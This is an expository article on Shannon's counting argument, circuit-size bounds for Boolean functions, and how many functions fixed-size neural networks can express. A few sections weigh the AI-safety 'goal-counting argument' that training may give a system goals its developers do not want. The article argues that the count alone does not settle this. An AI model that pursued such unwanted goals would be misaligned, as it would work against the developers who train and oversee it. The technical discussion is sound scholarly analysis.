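# Shannon's counting argument and what a fixed-size neural network can express

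## Functions, circuits and two kinds of counting argument

Shannon's counting argument is a proof that almost every Boolean function needs a circuit whose size grows exponentially with the length of the function's input. A Boolean function is a rule that turns a string of bits into a single bit. Claude Shannon, an American mathematician at Bell Labs, published the argument in *The Synthesis of Two Terminal Switching Circuits* (1949), a paper about the engineering problem of finding a switching circuit, preferably the best one, that does a given job.

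The same count applies to artificial neural networks. A network with a fixed number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) can express only a vanishing fraction of all the functions on its inputs. This bears on a dispute in AI safety, because some arguments about what goals a trained AI system will develop start from the number of goals it could have. People also call these "counting arguments", though the reasoning is quite different.

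### Boolean functions and truth tables

A Boolean function takes a string of n bits, each 0 or 1, and returns one bit. Two rules that give the same output on every input are the same function, even if they are worded differently. A function's truth table, which lists its output for every possible input, therefore determines the function. There are 2^n strings of n bits, so the table has 2^n entries.

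Jukna (2012), in *Boolean Function Complexity*, points out that one can code any property as a Boolean function, and gives being a prime number as an example. If we read a four-bit string as a number from 0 to 15 and output 1 when the number is prime, the truth table is 0011010100010100. Similarly, ten people form 45 pairs, so 45 bits can record who knows whom, and whether some four of them all know one another is a Boolean function of those bits.

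With two inputs the truth table has four entries. Each entry can be 0 or 1, so there are 2^4 = 16 functions. Here are all of them, with the input bits x and y written in the order xy.

| Function | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x AND y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| x AND NOT y | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| x | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| y AND NOT x | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| y | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
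| x XOR y | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| x OR y | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x NOR y | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x XNOR y (x equals y) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| NOT y | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| x OR NOT y | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| NOT x | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| y OR NOT x | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x NAND y | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| always 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Two of these functions ignore the input, and four depend on only one of the bits. XOR, short for "exclusive or", outputs 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1.

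For n inputs the same reasoning gives 2^(2^n) functions, because the truth table has 2^n entries with two choices for each. Each extra input squares the total. Three inputs give 256 functions, four give 65,536, five give about 4.3 billion and eight give about 1.2 × 10^77. For twenty bits, which is less than three characters of plain text, the number of Boolean functions is 2^1,048,576, which has more than 300,000 digits.

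### Circuits, gates and size

A truth table only lists a function's outputs, while a circuit gives a method for computing them. A circuit consists of gates that each take two bits and produce one. Jukna describes it as a sequence that starts with the input bits and adds gates one at a time, each applied to values already in the sequence. The value of the last gate is the output. There are no loops, and any number of later gates can use the same value.

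We can choose which gates to allow. The most generous choice, and the one to keep in mind, lets a gate compute any of the 16 functions in the table above, including NOT, which ignores one of the gate's two inputs. Jukna works mostly with AND, OR and NOT, and notes that similar results hold when all 16 functions are allowed.

The size of a circuit is the number of gates in it. A function's circuit size is the size of the smallest circuit that computes it. Arora and Barak (2007), in *Computational Complexity*, also count the n input bits, so their figure for the same circuit is higher by n.

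Suppose an engineer wants XOR and has OR, NAND and AND gates but no XOR gate. Three gates are enough:

| x | y | a = x OR y | b = x NAND y | output = a AND b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

This circuit has size 3. With only AND, OR and NOT available, the NAND takes two gates and the total rises to 4. With all 16 functions available, XOR is itself a gate, so its circuit size is 1. Any of the 16 gates can be built from at most four AND, OR and NOT gates, so changing the gate set multiplies a circuit's size by at most four, which hardly matters next to exponential growth.

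Every Boolean function has a circuit that computes it. One way to build the circuit is to make a small check for each input whose output is 1 in the truth table, so that each check recognizes exactly one input, and then OR all the checks together. This takes at most about n × 2^n gates for n inputs, or around 21 million for 20 inputs. Some functions need far fewer. A chain of 19 XOR gates can tell whether a string of 20 bits contains an odd number of 1s, while the method of separate checks would use about ten million gates. Shannon asked how many functions have similarly small circuits.

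### Neural networks as formulas with adjustable numbers

A neural network is a formula with adjustable numbers. The textbook section *Feedforward Neural Networks* describes the simplest kind as a chain of functions, f_n(…f_2(f_1(x))), in which each layer f_i turns one list of numbers into another. A layer typically multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds others called biases, and then applies a fixed operation. A common one is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves the rest unchanged. The weights and biases are the network's parameters.

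Kang, in *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a lecture at Seoul National University, works through a tiny network that computes XOR exactly. With its parameters filled in, the formula is:

- h1 = max(0, x + y)
- h2 = max(0, x + y − 1)
- output = h1 − 2 × h2

If both inputs are 0, then h1 and h2 are both 0 and so is the output. If exactly one input is 1, then h1 is 1, h2 is 0 and the output is 1. If both are 1, then h1 is 2, h2 is 1 and the output is 2 − 2 = 0.

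The network has nine parameters: four weights and two biases feeding h1 and h2, then two weights and a bias for the output. Several of them are 1 or 0 here, so they do not show. Changing the output weights from 1 and −2 to 1 and −1 makes the network compute OR, and changing them to 0 and 1 makes it compute AND. The network can compute all 16 functions in the table, each with some setting of these nine parameters. Different settings can also give the same function. For example, doubling every weight and bias that feeds h1 and h2 and halving the two output weights leaves the output unchanged.

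One can also build a neural network like a circuit, using neurons as logic gates. The University of Washington lecture *Neural Networks* splits XOR into "x and not y" and "y and not x", joined by an OR, and sets out to find weights that let a single artificial neuron compute each of these three operations.

A network is fixed-size if its designers set its architecture (which numbers feed into which), number of parameters and numerical precision before training. Training then sets the values of the parameters. It usually starts from random values, then repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Large language models are much longer formulas, with billions of parameters or more, and are trained on the same principle.

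A function is expressible by a given network if some setting of the network's parameters computes it. Training can only produce expressible functions, but it may well miss most of them, since there can be settings that no realistic training run would find.

### Why bits are enough

The XOR network returns exactly 0 or 1. Most networks return other numbers, so applying Shannon's count to them requires treating their inputs and outputs as bits.

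On an actual computer, a network's inputs and outputs are already bits. A language model receives text as a list of whole numbers, an image classifier receives a picture as a list of brightness values, and the machine stores each number in a fixed number of bits. Inputs have a maximum length, and shorter ones are padded to reach it. The outputs are also stored numbers, perhaps 16 bits each, and each output bit is a Boolean function of the input bits. A coarser function is often more interesting. For example, the question "Does the model give 'yes' a higher score than 'no'?" has a definite answer for each input, so it defines a Boolean function, as does any other yes-or-no question that the output settles.

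Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different outputs. Each input still has only one output if we count the random bits as additional inputs. Jukna treats circuits that use coin flips the same way.

The arithmetic inside the network is also an operation on bits. Arora and Barak note that if a chip of size C finishes a computation in time T, a circuit of size proportional to C × T can do the same computation. The network and the hardware it runs on can therefore be treated as one large circuit that takes both the data and the parameters as inputs. After training, the parameter inputs stay fixed at their final values. Arora and Barak call this "hardwiring" an input, and it leaves a circuit, no larger than before, that computes one function of the data. The functions a fixed-size network can express are the ones that some setting of its parameters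 produces.

### Two arguments with one name

Shannon's counting argument shows that most Boolean functions have no small circuit, because each circuit computes only one function and there are far fewer small circuits than Boolean functions.

Jukna traces the method to a 1942 paper by John Riordan and Shannon, which counted formulas, meaning circuits that may use each intermediate result only once. Shannon's 1949 paper extended the reasoning to circuits. There are far more functions than small circuits. According to the lecture notes *Tight bounds for circuits and counting arguments*, circuits of 2^n/(4n) gates compute at most one in every 2^(2^(n−2)) functions of n inputs. For 20 inputs, circuits of about 13,000 gates compute at most one function in 2^262,144.

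Textbooks and lectures often phrase the theorem in terms of probability. Umans, in *Circuit Lower Bounds*, states that a random Boolean function needs at least a constant times 2^n/n gates, with probability approaching 1 as n grows. "Random" means that every truth table is equally likely, so the probability is just the fraction of functions that need that many gates. The theorem holds whether or not anything actually picks functions this way.

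The goal-counting argument is about AI training. Many different goals would lead a system to behave well on its training examples, and most of those are goals that its developers would not want. Therefore, the argument goes, training will probably produce an unwanted goal. ("Goal" here means, loosely, an outcome that the system's behavior reliably works toward.)

A Boolean function of 20 input bits has a truth table with 2^20 = 1,048,576 entries. A thousand training examples, each with a different input and its correct output, fix a thousand of those entries and leave the other 1,047,576 free. So 2^1,047,576 functions fit the examples perfectly, and together they cover every possible combination of outputs on the remaining inputs. If only a few of those functions do what the developers intended, almost all the functions that fit the examples are unwanted.

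Shannon's argument is a theorem about what exists, but the goal-counting argument predicts what training will do, so it needs more than the fact that one kind of goal outnumbers another. It also needs a premise connecting how many goals of some kind there are with how likely training is to end up at one of them. Training starts from particular parameter values and adjusts them to reduce the error, rather than drawing a truth table at random, and it could favor some functions over others by a huge margin. Someone can therefore accept every number in the paragraph above and still reject the prediction, or believe the prediction for reasons unrelated to the count.

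Both arguments apply to fixed-size networks. The goal-counting argument starts from a vast collection of candidate goals, while Shannon's argument, extended to networks, shows that a given network can compute almost none of all possible functions. Does that limit shrink or reshape the set of goals the network could acquire?

A size limit can rule out most functions without changing the share that do what the developers want. Suppose, for illustration, that a million functions fit the training examples, a thousand of those do what the developers want, and a size limit leaves only a thousand of the million. If the limit removes wanted and unwanted functions at the same rate, about one wanted function survives, and the wanted share is still one in a thousand. If the wanted functions are mostly the ones with small circuits, they could make up nearly all of the survivors. If the wanted behavior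 is complicated, perhaps none of them survive. The limit removes 99.9% of the functions in every case, so one also has to know which functions it removes and how training chooses among the ones that remain.

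## Shannon's theorem and its proof

Shannon proved his theorem for relays, not logic gates. A relay is a switch that an electric current opens or closes, and the telephone exchanges of the 1940s used many of them. *The Synthesis of Two Terminal Switching Circuits* deals with networks that connect two terminals. Each wire has a contact that closes either when a particular input bit is 1 or when it is 0. The output is 1 if the closed contacts form an unbroken path between the terminals. XOR takes four contacts, arranged in two parallel paths. One path has a contact for "x is 1" followed by one for "y is 0", and the other has a contact for "x is 0" followed by one for "y is 1".

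The size of such a network is its number of contacts. Jukna (2012), in *Our Adversary*, gives Shannon's result as a pair of bounds. For any small positive number ε and large enough n, the hardest function of n inputs needs more than (1 − ε) × 2^n/n contacts, and no function needs more than 8 × 2^n/n. For 16 inputs, 2^n/n is 4,096. Frandsen and Miltersen (2005), in *Reviewing Bounds on the Circuit Size of the Hardest Functions*, give the upper bound with a 4 instead of an 8, but later improvements have made the difference irrelevant.

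In 1956 David Muller extended the result to gates. For any finite set of gates that can build every function, the number of gates needed for the hardest function of n inputs grows in proportion to 2^n/n. Computer scientists now usually state the theorem for gates, and for most functions instead of only the hardest. Beame and Sabharwal (2004), in *Circuit Complexity and the Polytime Hierarchy*, state that for any ε > 0, all but a fraction ε of the functions of n inputs need at least 2^n/n gates, minus a correction that becomes negligible relative to 2^n/n as n grows.

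### The count

The proof compares the number of functions with the number of small circuits. Take 16 inputs and circuits of 1,024 gates. A truth table for 16 inputs has 65,536 entries, so there are 2^65,536 functions.

We can count the circuits by numbering the gates from 1 to 1,024 and letting the last one give the output. A complete description of a circuit then lists, for each gate, which of the 16 two-input functions it computes and where its two inputs come from. Each input comes from one of the 16 input bits or one of the 1,024 gates, so it has 1,040 possible sources. Each gate therefore has 16 × 1,040 × 1,040 possible entries, which is about 17.3 million and less than 2^25. With 1,024 gates, there are fewer than 2^(25 × 1,024) = 2^25,600 descriptions.

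Each description specifies at most one function, so circuits of 1,024 gates compute fewer than 2^25,600 of the 2^65,536 functions, or less than one in 2^39,936.

This count overestimates the number of functions the circuits can compute, because some of the descriptions contain loops and so are not circuits, and a great many describe different circuits for the same function. The count also covers circuits with fewer than 1,024 gates, because one can pad a smaller circuit with gates that copy its output.

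The general argument has the same steps. All logarithms here are to base 2.

1. There are 2^(2^n) functions of n inputs.
2. A circuit with s gates has at most 16(s + n)^2 possible entries for each gate. If s is at least n, this is at most 64s^2. If s is also at least 64, it is at most s^3.
3. So there are at most (s^3)^s = 2^(3s log s) circuits with s gates.
4. Set s = 2^n/(4n). Then log s is less than n, and 3s log s is less than 3 × 2^n/(4n) × n, which is three quarters of 2^n.
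5. The fraction of functions that these circuits compute is therefore less than 2^(¾ × 2^n) / 2^(2^n) = 2^(−2^(n−2)).

Step 2 holds for this choice of s when there are at least 12 inputs. The lecture notes *Tight bounds for circuits and counting arguments* reach the same expression in step 3 for circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates.

For 16 inputs, 2^n/(4n) is exactly 1,024, and step 5 gives a fraction of one in 2^16,384. This is weaker than the figure above because steps 2 to 4 round up, but 2^16,384 still has 4,933 digits, and each additional input squares it.

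Shannon's crude counting argument works even though proving that any particular function needs a large circuit is notoriously difficult. Jukna explains that such proofs are hard because a small circuit may use a trick nobody has thought of, and a proof has to rule out every such trick. Counting avoids this problem because each circuit, however it works, takes up one place in the list of descriptions and computes one function.

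### Closing the gap to 2^n/n

The argument so far stops working at s = 2^n/(3n), where the bound on the number of circuits reaches the number of functions. Shannon's theorem covers circuit sizes up to 2^n/n. Most of this factor-of-three gap comes from counting the same circuit many times.

The numbers on the gates are arbitrary, so a circuit with s gates has s! (that is, s × (s − 1) × … × 1) possible numberings, and the list contains each as a separate description. Jukna adds the restriction that no two gates in a circuit compute the same function, so that every renumbering produces a different description. We can then divide the count by s!, which roughly cancels one of the two factors of s that each gate contributed through its two sources.

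Beame and Sabharwal carry this out for AND, OR and NOT gates and find that circuits of s gates compute at most (6e^2 × s)^(s+1) functions, where e is about 2.718. For 16 inputs, circuits of 3,700 gates therefore compute fewer than one function in 2^1,300. The first count covered only 1,024 gates, while 3,700 is about 90% of 4,096, and this percentage gets closer to 100% with more inputs.

Counting bits gives an informal explanation of why the answer is 2^n/n. After the correction for numbering, specifying a gate takes about log s bits, which is a little less than n for circuits of this size. A truth table contains 2^n bits, and most functions have no shorter description. If each gate can account for about n of those bits, the circuit needs about 2^n/n gates.

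Frandsen and Miltersen make this nearly exact by translating each circuit into a program for a machine that keeps a stack of bits. A "push" instruction puts an input or an earlier result on top, and an operation takes the top two bits off and puts one result back. The three-gate XOR circuit becomes push x, push y, OR, push x, push y, NAND, AND. Each push adds one bit to the stack, and each operation removes a net of one. Since the stack starts empty and ends with a single bit, a circuit with s gates gives s operations and s + 1 pushes.

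Only the pushes refer to anything, and each needs about log(n + s) bits to do it. The whole program fits into (s + 1)(7 + log(n + s)) bits, where the 7 covers the choice of operation and some rounding. If s gates are enough for every function, there must be at least as many programs as functions, so this length must be at least 2^n. Write L(n) for the circuit size of the hardest function of n inputs. Then

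L(n) ≥ (2^n/n) × (1 + (log n)/n − O(1/n)),

where O(1/n) stands for a quantity no larger than some constant times 1/n. The extra term (log n)/n appears because log s is about n − log n, not n, so each gate accounts for slightly fewer bits than the informal argument assumed.

The same method works for Shannon's relay networks. Jukna shows that there are at most (9t)^t ways to arrange t contacts, and each contact can have any of 2n labels, so networks with t contacts compute at most (18nt)^t functions. For t = (1 − ε) × 2^n/n and large n, this is a vanishing fraction of all Boolean functions of n variables. Riordan and Shannon's older bound for formulas is higher, at about 2^n/log n, so reusing intermediate results reduces the size needed for the hardest functions by a factor of about n/log n.

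### A circuit for any function

The lower bound is close to the best possible, because a circuit of roughly 2^n/n gates can compute any Boolean function of n inputs.

*Tight bounds for circuits and counting arguments* gives a fairly simple construction of a circuit for any function of n bits. Fixing the last input bit at 0 leaves one function of the other n − 1 bits, and fixing it at 1 leaves another. The construction builds a circuit for each and uses the last bit to select between their outputs. Each selection takes three gates if all 16 gate types are available. The two smaller functions are then split the same way. For 16 inputs, continuing down to functions of a single bit takes 32,767 selections, or about 98,000 gates.

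Stopping early makes the circuit smaller. With three bits left, there are 8,192 small functions to build but only 256 different functions of three bits, so we can build each of the 256 once, using fewer than 800 gates in all, and share them. The 8,191 selections use most of the total of about 25,000 gates. In general, we stop with about log n − 1 bits left, and the circuit has around six times 2^n/n gates.

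In 1958 the Soviet mathematician Oleg Lupanov brought that factor down to 1, or as close to 1 as one likes for large n. The construction starts by writing the truth table as a grid. Some of the input bits, called a, select the row, and the others, called b, select the column. Here is the four-bit function that recognizes primes, with b as the first two bits of the number and a as the last two:

| | b = 00 | b = 01 | b = 10 | b = 11 |
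|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a = 01 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| a = 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a = 11 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The next step is to cut the grid into horizontal bands, here the top two rows and the bottom two. Within a band, each column contains a short pattern of bits, and columns often share a pattern. In the top band, columns 01 and 11 both contain "0, 1" from top to bottom, so a single test finds the primes 5 and 13 by checking that b is 01 or 11 and a is 01. The bottom band needs two tests, one for column 00, which contains "1, 1" and gives 2 and 3, and one for columns 01 and 10, which both contain "0, 1" and give 7 and 11. The function is the OR of these three tests.

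Nothing is saved on a table this small. On a large one, the main cost is one OR gate for each column in each band, which attaches the column to the others with its pattern. If a band has r rows, that single gate deals with r entries of the truth table, so about 2^n/r gates are enough for this step. Taller bands are better, up to a point: a band of r rows has 2^r possible patterns, and the circuit needs some gates for every one of them. Frandsen and Miltersen use about 2 log n bits for the rows and make each band about n − 3 log n rows high. All the other costs are then small next to 2^n/n, and

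L(n) ≤ (2^n/n) × (1 + 3(log n)/n + O(1/n)).

This fits the informal information argument that a gate can account for at most about n bits of the truth table. Most gates in Lupanov's circuit account for nearly n bits each.

The convergence is slow, though. With the standard choices for 16 inputs, the bands have only four rows and the circuit has 20,480 gates, five times 2^n/n. Counted the same way, the number of gates exceeds 2^n/n by about 50% for 64 inputs and about 4% for 1,000.

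### How close the two bounds are

Frandsen and Miltersen's lower and upper bounds have the same leading term, 2^n/n, but differ in the next term, which has log n in the lower bound and 3 log n in the upper bound. Jack Lutz had proved a slightly weaker lower bound in 1992, with log n multiplied by any constant below 1.

Yamamoto (2011), in *A tighter lower bound on the circuit size*, announced a lower bound with 2 log n. The idea was to sort circuits by how many of their gates feed two or more later gates, and to count each group separately. The bound is wrong. Lozhkin and Shiganov, in *On a Modification of Lupanov’s Method with More Uniform Distribution of Fan-out*, pointed out that it contradicts an upper bound that Lozhkin had already obtained in the 1990s:

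L(n) ≤ (2^n/n) × (1 + (log n + log log n + O(1))/n).

For large n, 2 log n is greater than log n + log log n plus any constant, so Yamamoto's lower bound would exceed a proven upper bound. Lozhkin and Shiganov also refuted the bound more directly. Yamamoto's count implies that nearly optimal circuits for all functions cannot have a fixed share of gates that each feed several others. Lozhkin and Shiganov constructed nearly optimal circuits for all functions in which, for almost all functions, at least about one gate in 32 feeds exactly two others.

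Lozhkin first stated the upper bound without proof in 1996, proved it in a doctoral dissertation a year later, and published a simpler proof in *Refined Bounds on Shannon's Function for Complexity of Circuits of Functional Elements* (2022). The upper bound and the lower bound containing log n − O(1) leave a gap of only log log n plus a constant in the second term.

### Nearly all functions are about as hard as the hardest

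Lozhkin and Shiganov show that almost all functions of n inputs need circuits of size greater than 2^n/(n − log n + 5) − n, which matches the best lower bound for the hardest function up to the constant. Because the upper bound applies to every function, the ratio between the circuit sizes of the hardest function and a typical one approaches 1 as n grows.

So the sizes are not spread evenly between small and large, because the number of computable functions grows so quickly with the number of gates. Near 2^n/n gates, each additional gate adds nearly n bits to the logarithm of the bound on that number. If circuits are limited to 99% of 2^n/n gates, then for large n they can compute at most about 2^(0.99 × 2^n) functions, which is one in 2^(0.01 × 2^n) of all functions. For 50 inputs, 0.01 × 2^n is about 11 trillion, so lowering the limit from 2^n/n by 1% excludes almost every function.

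In 2005 the computer scientist Donald Knuth settled the case of five inputs, a small case that theorems for large n leave open. He found the smallest circuit for each of the 4,294,967,296 functions of five inputs, allowing all 16 gate types. Swapping or negating inputs, or negating the output, does not change the number of gates in Knuth's count, so functions that differ only in these ways form one class. This left 616,126 classes to solve.

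*Five-input Boolean circuits*, a post on the mathematics blog cp4space, explains that the search worked upward from easy functions to hard ones. If two functions have circuits of p and q gates, joining the circuits with one more gate gives a circuit of p + q + 1 gates for a third function. Replacing one of a circuit's input bits with a gate's output also gives a larger circuit. Knuth searched separately for the circuits that neither method could produce. Six classes remained unresolved, each known to need 11 or 12 gates, and further computation showed that 11 were enough for all but one of them.

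Haaswijk, Testa and colleagues, in *Classifying Functions with Exact Synthesis*, tabulate the results. The shares in the last column follow from their counts.

| Gates needed | Number of functions | Share of all functions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | under 0.000001% |
| 1 | 100 | 0.000002% |
| 2 | 1,140 | 0.00003% |
| 3 | 11,570 | 0.0003% |
| 4 | 109,826 | 0.003% |
| 5 | 995,240 | 0.02% |
| 6 | 8,430,800 | 0.2% |
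| 7 | 63,401,728 | 1.5% |
| 8 | 383,877,392 | 8.9% |
| 9 | 1,519,125,536 | 35.4% |
| 10 | 2,123,645,248 | 49.4% |
| 11 | 195,366,784 | 4.5% |
| 12 | 1,920 | 0.00004% |

The first two rows are easy to check by hand. The 12 functions with no gates are the two constants, the five input bits and their five negations, all of which Knuth's count treats as free. (If NOT and the constants cost a gate, seven of these move down one row and nothing else changes.) For one gate, we can choose two inputs out of five in 10 ways, and 10 of the 16 two-input functions depend on both inputs, which gives 100 functions.

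Only 0.026% of the functions need five gates or fewer, and 10.6% need eight or fewer. About 85% need 9 or 10. The average is roughly 9.5 gates, and the hardest 1,920 functions need 12. Up to six gates, each row has at least eight times as many functions as the row before. That growth cannot continue once most of the functions are used up, so most of them are in the last few rows.

The concentration is already visible for four inputs, where 75% of the 65,536 functions need 5 or 6 gates and the maximum is 7. It does not depend much on the type of gate. When Haaswijk and colleagues repeated the five-input calculation with three-input gates, no function needed more than five gates, and almost 99% needed four or five.

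For five inputs, the simple count also greatly overestimates how many functions small circuits can compute. With three gates there are 16 × 8 × 8 = 1,024 possible entries per gate and hence 2^30 descriptions, so the count shows only that at most a quarter of the functions have circuits of three gates. The true number is 12,822, or about one in 335,000. With four gates the count exceeds the number of functions, so it rules none of them out. The formula 2^n/n is also inaccurate here, giving 6.4 gates for five inputs, about half the true maximum. Haaswijk and colleagues considered a similar table for six inputs infeasible with their method because it would have to cover more than 200 trillion classes.

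### What the proof assumes

The proof does not depend on any unproved conjecture. Many results about what computers cannot do efficiently assume that P is not equal to NP, which is the conjecture that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not quick to find. Shannon's theorem holds whether or not that conjecture is true. It also applies to circuits that no engineer or algorithm could ever find, because the count includes every possible circuit. However, the proof does not identify any specific hard function.

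The counting argument needs only a finite list of descriptions, each of which determines one function. If the list is shorter than the number of functions, some functions are missing from it, and if it is much shorter, almost all of them are. *Tight bounds for circuits and counting arguments* applies the argument to a different problem, in which two people each hold a string of n bits and exchange messages to compute some function of both strings. One of them can always send the whole string, which takes n bits. Counting the possible systems of messages shows that for some functions every system needs at least n − 2 bits.

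The argument would fail for a device whose dial could take any real value, if every setting could give a different function. There would be infinitely many descriptions, so comparing their number with 2^(2^n) would not rule out any function. If the dial has only 65,536 positions, its setting adds 16 bits to the description and the count works as before.

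## Counting the functions a neural network can express

In principle, a network's weights can take any real value, like the dial for which Shannon's count fails. This is less of a problem for ordinary neurons, because small changes to the weights usually leave the function unchanged. This is easiest to see in a single neuron.

### One neuron

A threshold neuron outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs plus its bias is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. With two input bits and both weights set to 1, a bias of −1 gives OR and a bias of −2 gives AND. A threshold function is any function that a threshold neuron can compute with some choice of weights and bias.

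Of the 16 functions of two inputs, 14 are threshold functions, and the exceptions are XOR and XNOR. Suppose a neuron with weights a and b and bias c computed XOR. Its totals on inputs 00 and 11 are c and a + b + c. Both would have to be negative, so their sum, a + b + 2c, would be negative. Its totals on the other two inputs, a + c and b + c, would have to be at least 0. But they have the same sum, a + b + 2c, which would then have to be at least 0, a contradiction. XNOR fails in the same way with the signs reversed.

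The eight possible combinations of three binary inputs are the corners of a cube. The neuron divides the cube with a plane and outputs 1 on one side. The plane can cut off no corners (1 way), a single corner (8 ways), two corners that share an edge (12 ways) or three corners of one face (24 ways). Each of these 45 cuts gives two functions, since either side can output 1. A plane can also split the corners four and four. The corners with output 1 are then either a whole face (6 ways) or one corner and its three neighbors (8 ways). The total is 2 × 45 + 14 = 104 functions.

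Exact counts exist for up to nine inputs:

| Inputs | Boolean functions | Threshold functions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 14 | 87.5% |
| 3 | 256 | 104 | 41% |
| 4 | 65,536 | 1,882 | 2.9% |
| 5 | 4,294,967,296 | 94,572 | 0.002% |
| 6 | 1.8 × 10^19 | 15,028,134 | 1 in 10^12 |
| 9 | 1.3 × 10^154 | 1.4 × 10^17 | 1 in 10^137 |

*Separability is not the best goal for machine learning* (2018) gives 1,880 for four inputs, because it lists the two constant functions separately.

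The count stays finite even though the weights are real numbers. A neuron with n inputs has n weights and a bias, so each setting is a point in a space of n + 1 dimensions. Each possible input cuts this space in two: on one side of the cut the neuron outputs 1 for that input, and on the other side 0. The 2^n inputs make 2^n flat cuts, and all the settings within one region compute the same function. The number of threshold functions is therefore the number of regions, and geometry limits how many regions a given number of flat cuts can make. Writing C(m, k) for the number of ways to choose k things from m, the limit here is

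2 × [C(2^n − 1, 0) + C(2^n − 1, 1) + … + C(2^n − 1, n)].

For two inputs, this bound is 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14, which is the exact number of functions a neuron can compute. For three inputs, it is 128, slightly above the true count of 104. For two or more inputs, the bound is below 2^(n²), so a neuron with 20 inputs can compute fewer than 2^400 of the 2^1,048,576 Boolean functions of those inputs.

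Mathematicians have known this upper bound since the early 1960s, but the best lower bound fell short of it by a factor that could grow exponentially with n. *Boolean Threshold Functions, Neuron Capacity, and Memory Retrieval* (Xie, 2026) closed the gap by proving that the number of threshold functions is 2 × C(2^n − 1, n), with a relative error that shrinks at least as fast as 1/n^99 (any fixed exponent can replace 99). In bits, that is n² − log(n!) + 1, plus an error that vanishes as n grows. The main step was to show that the cuts rarely meet in ways that merge regions, so they make almost as many regions as geometry allows. Xie also links to a ChatGPT conversation containing a proof of a weaker form of the theorem. The formula is for large n. At nine inputs it gives about 1.2 × 10^19, about 85 times the true number.

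### The capacity of a whole network

Baldi and Vershynin (2019), in *The capacity of feedforward neural networks*, extended the count to networks with many neurons. They define a network's capacity as the base-2 logarithm of the number of different functions it can compute as its weights vary. A network that could express every Boolean function of n inputs would have a capacity of 2^n bits.

Their networks consist of layers of threshold neurons, with every neuron connected to every neuron in the next layer. Suppose there are n_1 input bits, n_2 neurons in the next layer, and so on up to n_L outputs. The capacity is then, up to a constant factor, the sum over k from 1 to L − 1 of

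min(n_1, …, n_k) × n_k × n_(k+1).

The upper bound in this result follows from the region count. A neuron with n_k inputs that receives only S different input patterns can compute at most about S^(n_k) functions of them, which is n_k × log S bits. The narrowest layer so far limits how many patterns a layer can pass on, so log S is at most min(n_1, …, n_k). Layer k+1 has n_(k+1) such neurons, and summing over the layers gives the formula. The upper bound holds without any extra constant if every layer before the output has at least four neurons.

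For a network with 100 inputs, layers of 10 and 100 neurons, and a single output, the first term is 100 × 100 × 10 = 100,000 bits. The layer of 10 can produce only 1,024 patterns, so it acts as a bottleneck, and the remaining terms are 10 × 10 × 100 = 10,000 and 10 × 100 × 1 = 1,000. The capacity is therefore at most 111,000 bits, while expressing all functions of 100 inputs would take 2^100 bits, or about 10^30.

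The lower bound was harder to prove, since two networks with different hidden neurons might still compute the same function overall. Baldi and Vershynin avoid this problem by using some of the input bits to select which hidden neuron's answer reaches the output. Changing what any of those neurons computes then changes the overall function. Their bound needs a mild condition that stops later layers from being exponentially wider than earlier ones.

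The minimum in the formula is never more than n_1, so the capacity is at most n_1 × W, where W is the number of weights. Each weight therefore contributes at most n_1 bits on average, however precisely it is set. A network of threshold neurons thus needs at least 2^n/n weights to express every function of n inputs. The same expression appears in Shannon's theorem, where it counts gates instead of weights. A network with 10^12 real-valued weights cannot express every function of n inputs once n reaches 46.

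The network's capacity is also the maximum number of bits that training can transfer from the examples into its behavior, because any further detail in the weights does not change the outputs.

### Parameters with a fixed number of bits

On a computer, each parameter has a fixed number of bits, so a much cruder count works for every architecture. P parameters of b bits each have 2^(bP) possible settings. Each setting computes one function, so the network can express at most 2^(bP) functions. This bound does not depend on the type of neuron, the number of layers or the precision of the intermediate arithmetic.

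A network with 10^12 parameters of 16 bits each has 1.6 × 10^13 bits, or two terabytes, of parameters. The truth table of a function of 43 input bits has 2^43, or about 8.8 × 10^12, entries, which is fewer than the network's bits. With 44 input bits, the table has about 1.76 × 10^13 entries, which is more. The network therefore cannot express every function once the input reaches 44 bits, or five and a half bytes.

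At exactly 44 bits, the fraction of functions that it can express is at most

2^(1.6 × 10^13) / 2^(1.76 × 10^13), or about 2^(−1.6 × 10^12).

As a decimal, this number has nearly 500 billion zeros between the point and the first nonzero digit. Adding one input bit lowers the exponent from −1.6 trillion to about −19 trillion.

This count assumes a single output bit. If the network instead picks one of 65,536 possible words, its output has 16 bits, so the full table of outputs is 16 times as long. The network then cannot express some functions with 40 or more input bits.

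A larger network does not raise the limit by much, because the number of functions grows so quickly:

| Parameters | Bits per parameter | Cannot express every function from |
|---|---|---|
| 10^6 | 16 | 24 inputs |
| 10^9 | 16 | 34 inputs |
| 10^12 | 8 | 43 inputs |
| 10^12 | 16 | 44 inputs |
| 10^12 | 32 | 45 inputs |
| 10^15 | 16 | 54 inputs |

Doubling the precision adds one input bit, and multiplying the number of parameters by a thousand adds ten. Current practice tends toward lower precision. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) lists two 8-bit and two 16-bit number formats among those developers use for neural networks.

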